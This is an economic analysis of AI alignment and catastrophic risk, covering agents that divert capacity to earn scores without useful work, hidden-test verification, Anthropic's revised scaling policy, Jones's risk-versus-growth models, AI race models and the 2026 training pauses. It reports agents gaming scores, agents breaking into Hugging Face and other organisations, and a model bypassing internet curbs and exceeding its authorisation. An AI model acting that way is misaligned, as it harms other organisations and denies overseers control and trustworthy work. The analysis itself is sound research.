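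This discipline works only if the agent's objective includes the firm's profit. An agent that pursued only its score would divert everything, whatever happened to prices.

The risk of a shared loss weakens the discipline. In the model, when agents divert more, an event that destroys part of every firm's income becomes more likely. The event would reduce profits but leave the agents' scores unchanged. As it becomes more likely, useful work counts for less in the agents' objective, so they divert more and raise the risk further. Pinter cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of one firm's agents imposing costs on another.

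If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can end up in very different states. In an extreme example where the event destroys 99% of output, agents may divert about 3% of their capacity, with a 14% chance of the event, or about 87%, with a 99% chance. Either outcome can sustain itself, because the agents' choices depend on how much diversion they expect from the others.

Owners also ignore how their investment in AI affects wages and the shared risk. In the one-industry version of the model, they usually install too much capacity. In one example, the best amount is 14% less than the market amount. With two industries, the result can reverse. If device makers use more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce, and its higher price draws software agents back to useful work. The model therefore gives no general reason to tax all AI capacity.

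Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn a score without doing the work. If every firm buys more verification, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so more is not always better. But Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can raise welfare.

Suppose each firm has 100 units of capacity, of which its agent diverts 10. If every firm bought two fewer units and spent the money on tests that reduced diversion to eight, each would still have 90 units doing useful work, but the risk of a shared loss would be lower. A single firm would have little reason to do this just to lower the shared risk, because nearly all of the reduction would benefit others.

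Lacking measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, Pinter asked four AI models to estimate the main parameters for 10,000 imaginary software firms. Each model gave three assessments. The central estimates imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a shared loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. But in two of the 36 scenarios the models also supplied, the chance of a loss was about 68% and 83%.

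These figures are weak evidence about real firms. The low rate of diversion comes almost directly from the AI systems' estimates. Those systems probably learned from much the same text, so twelve similar answers are far weaker evidence than twelve independent measurements. The model is more useful for showing what to measure, especially how much agents' misbehaviour at one firm raises the risk for others.

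### What buyers choose

A good test of demand for alignment would be to sell two versions of one model that differ only in alignment training and compare what customers pay for each. The existing evidence is less direct.

Some evidence suggests that buyers would pay for reliability. Checking and correcting output was the most common difficulty for academics in OpenAI's survey, so a model that needed less checking and correction should be worth more to them. The software company that aimed to double its engineers' output was willing to pay for AI that it trusted to some extent, but its rapidly rising spending on Claude Code doesn't show how much of the value came from reliability rather than speed.

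Other evidence suggests that buyers often can't recognise reliability. In the sycophancy experiments, most of the students repairing programs noticed no difference between the chatbots, although one helped them far more. People discussing policy were less satisfied with the chatbot told to put accuracy first. A developer that simply followed its customers' ratings would have little reason to choose the more reliable system, and would sometimes have a reason to avoid it. OpenAI partly followed such ratings in an update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew.

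Companies with good tests can judge reliability better than individual users can, but they also need reliability less, because their tests catch many of the errors. Buyers whose work is hard to check would gain the most from an aligned system, but they are also the least able to tell which system is better aligned.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The argument about externalities implies that companies will pay for safeguards that are cheap or that customers want, but hesitate over expensive ones that mainly protect other people. Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, are some evidence of this.

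*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if necessary, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's pledge was less firm than it seemed. The first version, from September 2023, allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of danger. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that the pledge was binding.

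Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

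Version 3.0 still includes promises to delay, but these depend on competitors. The promises apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
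| One competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic revised the policy three more times in April and May 2026.

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, the company said that it had introduced these alone at reasonable cost, but that it might not be able to do the same with stronger ones (Anthropic, 2026). It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop governments from stealing models. Anthropic therefore kept the safeguards it could afford alone and made the most expensive ones depend on others, much as one would expect from the externality argument.

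Companies can reduce the cost of caution by each promising to pause if the other does, but pausing may still be unprofitable. Suppose pausing alone would cost a company $10 billion because customers would move to its rival, while a joint pause would cost each company only $3 billion. The joint pause would also spare each company $2 billion of expected harm and the rest of society $50 billion. Each company would still lose $1 billion, so neither would pause for profit. They would have to care about the harm to others, or a government would have to make them pay for it.

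Anthropic's change in policy isn't clear proof that competition prevents safety. The company gave other reasons, including that it could not clearly tell from tests whether a model was dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. It also said that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals did not, had not yet arisen. A company that profits from continuing development also has an interest in concluding that a pause would achieve nothing.

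Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. They think dropping the pledge makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would pause.

Companies sometimes pay for safeguards that their customers dislike. Anthropic's broad filters on Claude Fable 5 are an example, and 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's policy since 2023. Their reasons may be partly commercial, such as avoiding lawsuits or stricter laws, and partly moral. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, but by then the breach had already caused damage and become public.

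## Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk and delay

A company that pauses its work on AI may protect people who never use its products, but it also delays any benefits to them. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes and how much people lose by waiting. Economists have recently tried to measure both on the same scale.

### How much risk extra income is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a fraction *g* and brings a probability δ of human extinction. Society should keep using the AI as long as

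$$\delta\, v(c) \le g$$

Here *c* is consumption per person, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, the gain of 10% exceeds the expected loss of 6%, so using it is worthwhile.

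The answer changes as people get richer, because life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. In this example, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

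| γ | Best length of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss would be 12% from the start, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the table is useful for seeing how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk, not as a recommendation.

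When γ is 2, wellbeing on Jones's scale is 6 for the average American today and can never exceed 7, however rich that person becomes. People on low incomes have more to gain, so a poor person might sensibly accept a risk of extinction that a rich person would refuse, although both would be exposed to it.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it introduces the AI. If γ is 2 and the AI brings unlimited wealth overnight, wellbeing stays at its ceiling of 7. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year, so the total value is 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350. Without AI, ordinary growth of 2% a year would slowly bring wellbeing close to that ceiling, and the total would be 325. Unlimited wealth is therefore worth a risk of at most 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

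If the AI also halves the death rate to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The total then rises to 7 ÷ 0.015, or 467, and the acceptable risk rises to 30.4%. Extra years don't lose their value in the way extra money does, and Jones points out that they are measured in the same units as the risk of extinction. The table gives his results for an AI that raises growth to 10% a year.

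| γ | Highest acceptable risk, higher growth only | Highest acceptable risk, higher growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones finds that people who care more about future generations would accept less risk only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If it does, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many future generations would live longer too.

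These high figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that AI would halve the death rate, a far bigger achievement than any described so far. The second is that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree with the second assumption, and that a more cautious view of extinction would lower the acceptable risk.

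### What to spend on reducing the risk

Society can also try to make AI safer before using it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. American government agencies use roughly this value. For a 1% risk of death, the calculation is

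$$0.01 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000 \text{ per person}$$

This is more than a year's income, since American GDP is about $85,000 per person, but it is a one-time payment that protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 6% of income a year, and over ten years to about 12%. Society should pay that much only if the money would remove the whole risk.

Many AI researchers think the risk is higher than 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Nobody can check such estimates against experience. Better alignment would address only part of the risk. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones worries both about a superintelligent AI wiping people out and about people using AI to make a deadly virus. A system that faithfully obeyed such people would make the second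 danger worse.

Jones then models how much society should spend on reducing the risk. In his main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

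The 15.8% doesn't fit his starting value of $10 million per life. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person, but reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point would be worth only about $33,000, and removing all of the removable risk only $50,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model values a life in years of consumption but measures spending against ten years of income at once.

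The $100,000 figure does not depend on the model, so it still applies to a smaller programme. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. At the effectiveness Jones assumes in his main case, it would cut the risk by only about 0.03 points. The first research projects could be much more effective than that, because funders can start with the most promising ones. But this is a guess about safety research, and the value of a life provides no evidence for or against it.

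Jones's calculation leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive now. They don't rely on the enormous number of people who might live later, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices today, which no democratic government could adopt.

### Adopting AI slowly while its dangers are uncertain

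Another way to reduce the expected damage is to introduce AI gradually and learn along the way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. One of their examples is AI in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it had clearly harmed students' learning.

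Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none is coming. If μ₀ is the initial probability that the technology is disastrous, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, the probability after *t* quiet years is

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

Acemoglu and Lensman set μ₀, the initial probability that the technology can cause a disaster, at 20%. They assume that if it can, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05 per year. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

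If the two technologies are equally suited to an industry, it should switch when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

*Q* is output and *g* is its growth rate, with *N* for the new technology and *O* for the old. The left side is the extra output from switching to the new technology. On the right, η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and μλη is the yearly chance that disaster strikes and it cannot switch back. The brackets contain the value of the old output the industry would then lose and of the damage it would keep causing. ρ is the discount rate, and *d* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output.

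Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of industries would be unable to abandon the new technology if it proved harmful, and that the damage would be one to five times output. In their model, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. More capable AI does more damage when it goes wrong, so the potential damage also grows faster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of it. If the damage is smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

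Alignment could shorten the wait by making a disaster less likely. In the slower-growth example, the formula implies that an industry where a disaster would cause damage of three times its output should switch after about 35 years. If better alignment cut the initial probability of disaster from 20% to 10%, the industry should switch after about 25 years. It would then use the technology for about ten more years, a benefit that a study of today's users would not measure.

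The dates are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover most problems through use, they learn less by waiting, and it may be better to experiment in a few industries first. A government could allow this by letting low-risk industries adopt AI and making high-risk ones wait. Companies left to themselves would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage.

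### What a delay has to achieve

About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could halve the death rate, delaying it by a year would mean about 30 million deaths that it might have prevented, as well as a year of lost income. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient who refuses the surgery because it might kill them overlooks the danger of leaving the condition untreated.

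This is a serious argument, and we can use Jones's second model to calculate the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would justify a delay. The table gives the results, assuming that γ is 2, that AI would bring unlimited wealth as soon as society introduced it, and that introducing it today carries a 10% risk of extinction. The numbers follow from Jones's formulas, but he does not report them.

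| Length of delay | If AI also halves the death rate | If AI brings only wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.02 percentage points | 0.003 percentage points |
| One year | 0.5 points | 0.08 points |
| Two years | 1.0 points | 0.16 points |

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for "an extra year or two". If AI would halve the death rate, two extra years would be worthwhile if safety work cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but a cut to 9.5% would not be enough. If AI would bring only wealth, even the smaller cut would be enough. If γ is 1.01, however, people value extra wealth much more, and a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 1.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, even if nobody lived longer.

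Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's first paper to include a pause for safety work. The code originally used to calculate the best length of pause was faulty and could return a length that was better than similar lengths but not the best overall. A correction in August 2025 reports that, with the code repaired, a pause of some length is worthwhile in some of the cases.

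The table probably overstates how many lives would be lost by waiting, because it assumes that AI halves the death rate immediately. Researchers would still have to test new treatments in laboratories and on patients. If a treatment needs ten years of trials and the trials can't start until AI has designed it, a year's delay in AI still delays the treatment by a year. But if laboratories already have more candidates than they can test, the same delay may hold treatments back by much less. A pause in training the most advanced models would also leave existing ones in use, including specialised systems such as those for breast screening.

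Delaying AI makes it safer only if people use the time well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment research and draw money and people away from it. A pause could reverse both effects, or it could leave safety researchers without the advanced models they need to study. Reducing the risk by half a percentage point in a year is a modest target if safety work succeeds, but it is impossible if nothing changes during that year.

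### Rivals who may not wait

The other main objection to delay is that competitors would keep developing AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk rises.

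With enough competitors, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an invented example, two companies are equally likely to win, and winning is worth $50 billion if all goes well. There is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company $100 billion, whichever of them causes it.

| What the company does | Expected gain from winning | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total |
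|---|---|---|---|
| Races against its rival | $15 billion | $40 billion | −$25 billion |
| Stops while its rival continues | 0 | $40 billion | −$40 billion |
| Stops along with its rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each company would be better off if both stopped, but racing is better than stopping alone. Making the catastrophe worse would not change this, because it would add the same amount to the first two rows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop a race.

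The example assumes that one company's decision to stop has no effect on the other, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, and its rivals believe it, they should slow down too because they have less need to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which high risk rules out endless racing, but companies find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities from one another.

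This gives some support to Amodei's first proposal, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match it. Evaluators could tell rivals whether a company had slowed down, but neither pledge binds developers in other countries.

Limiting every company's computing power does not always reduce risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can also lower the risk when there are few companies, because each company can do more safety work. Competition can also cause too much delay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of being first can make companies release AI too early, but that some may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

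The same argument arises between countries, since an American pause might let China take the lead. Two legal scholars reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) that the competition with China isn't really a race and isn't worth pursuing. Even if they are wrong, critics of a pause can't fully rely on both the harm from delay and the likelihood that rivals will continue. If rivals continue at full speed, new medicines and higher incomes arrive almost as soon, so one company's pause leads to few additional deaths. The pause also removes little risk, and may increase it if the rivals are less careful. If everyone stops, the delay does far more harm but can also make a far bigger difference to safety.

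### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for use. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached other organisations during tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

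In September, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

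Public reports give the length of some of these pauses but don't measure the resulting losses. To estimate those losses, researchers would need to know what customers would have done with the delayed models and what they did instead. Most could keep using GPT-6 Astra or switch to another company's model, so they lost only the extra benefit of the new model over the next best one. That benefit may be small or even negative if the new model exceeds its authority, because users would have to spend more time checking it and repairing the damage.

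OpenAI could lose more from a pause than society does. If a customer who would have paid $1 million for GPT-6.1 Astra buys a nearly identical service from a competitor, OpenAI loses the sale but the customer loses almost nothing. A company's lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of what everyone else loses from its pause.

The benefits of a pause are just as hard to measure. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. This is more promising than waiting for a fixed date, because the pause lasts until someone has done the work. Even if a two-week pause delayed advanced AI for the whole world, and that AI would have halved the death rate, the pause would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 5,000. Fixing a fault that would otherwise have reappeared in a much more capable model could plausibly achieve that,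 but nobody can detect so small a change in the risk.
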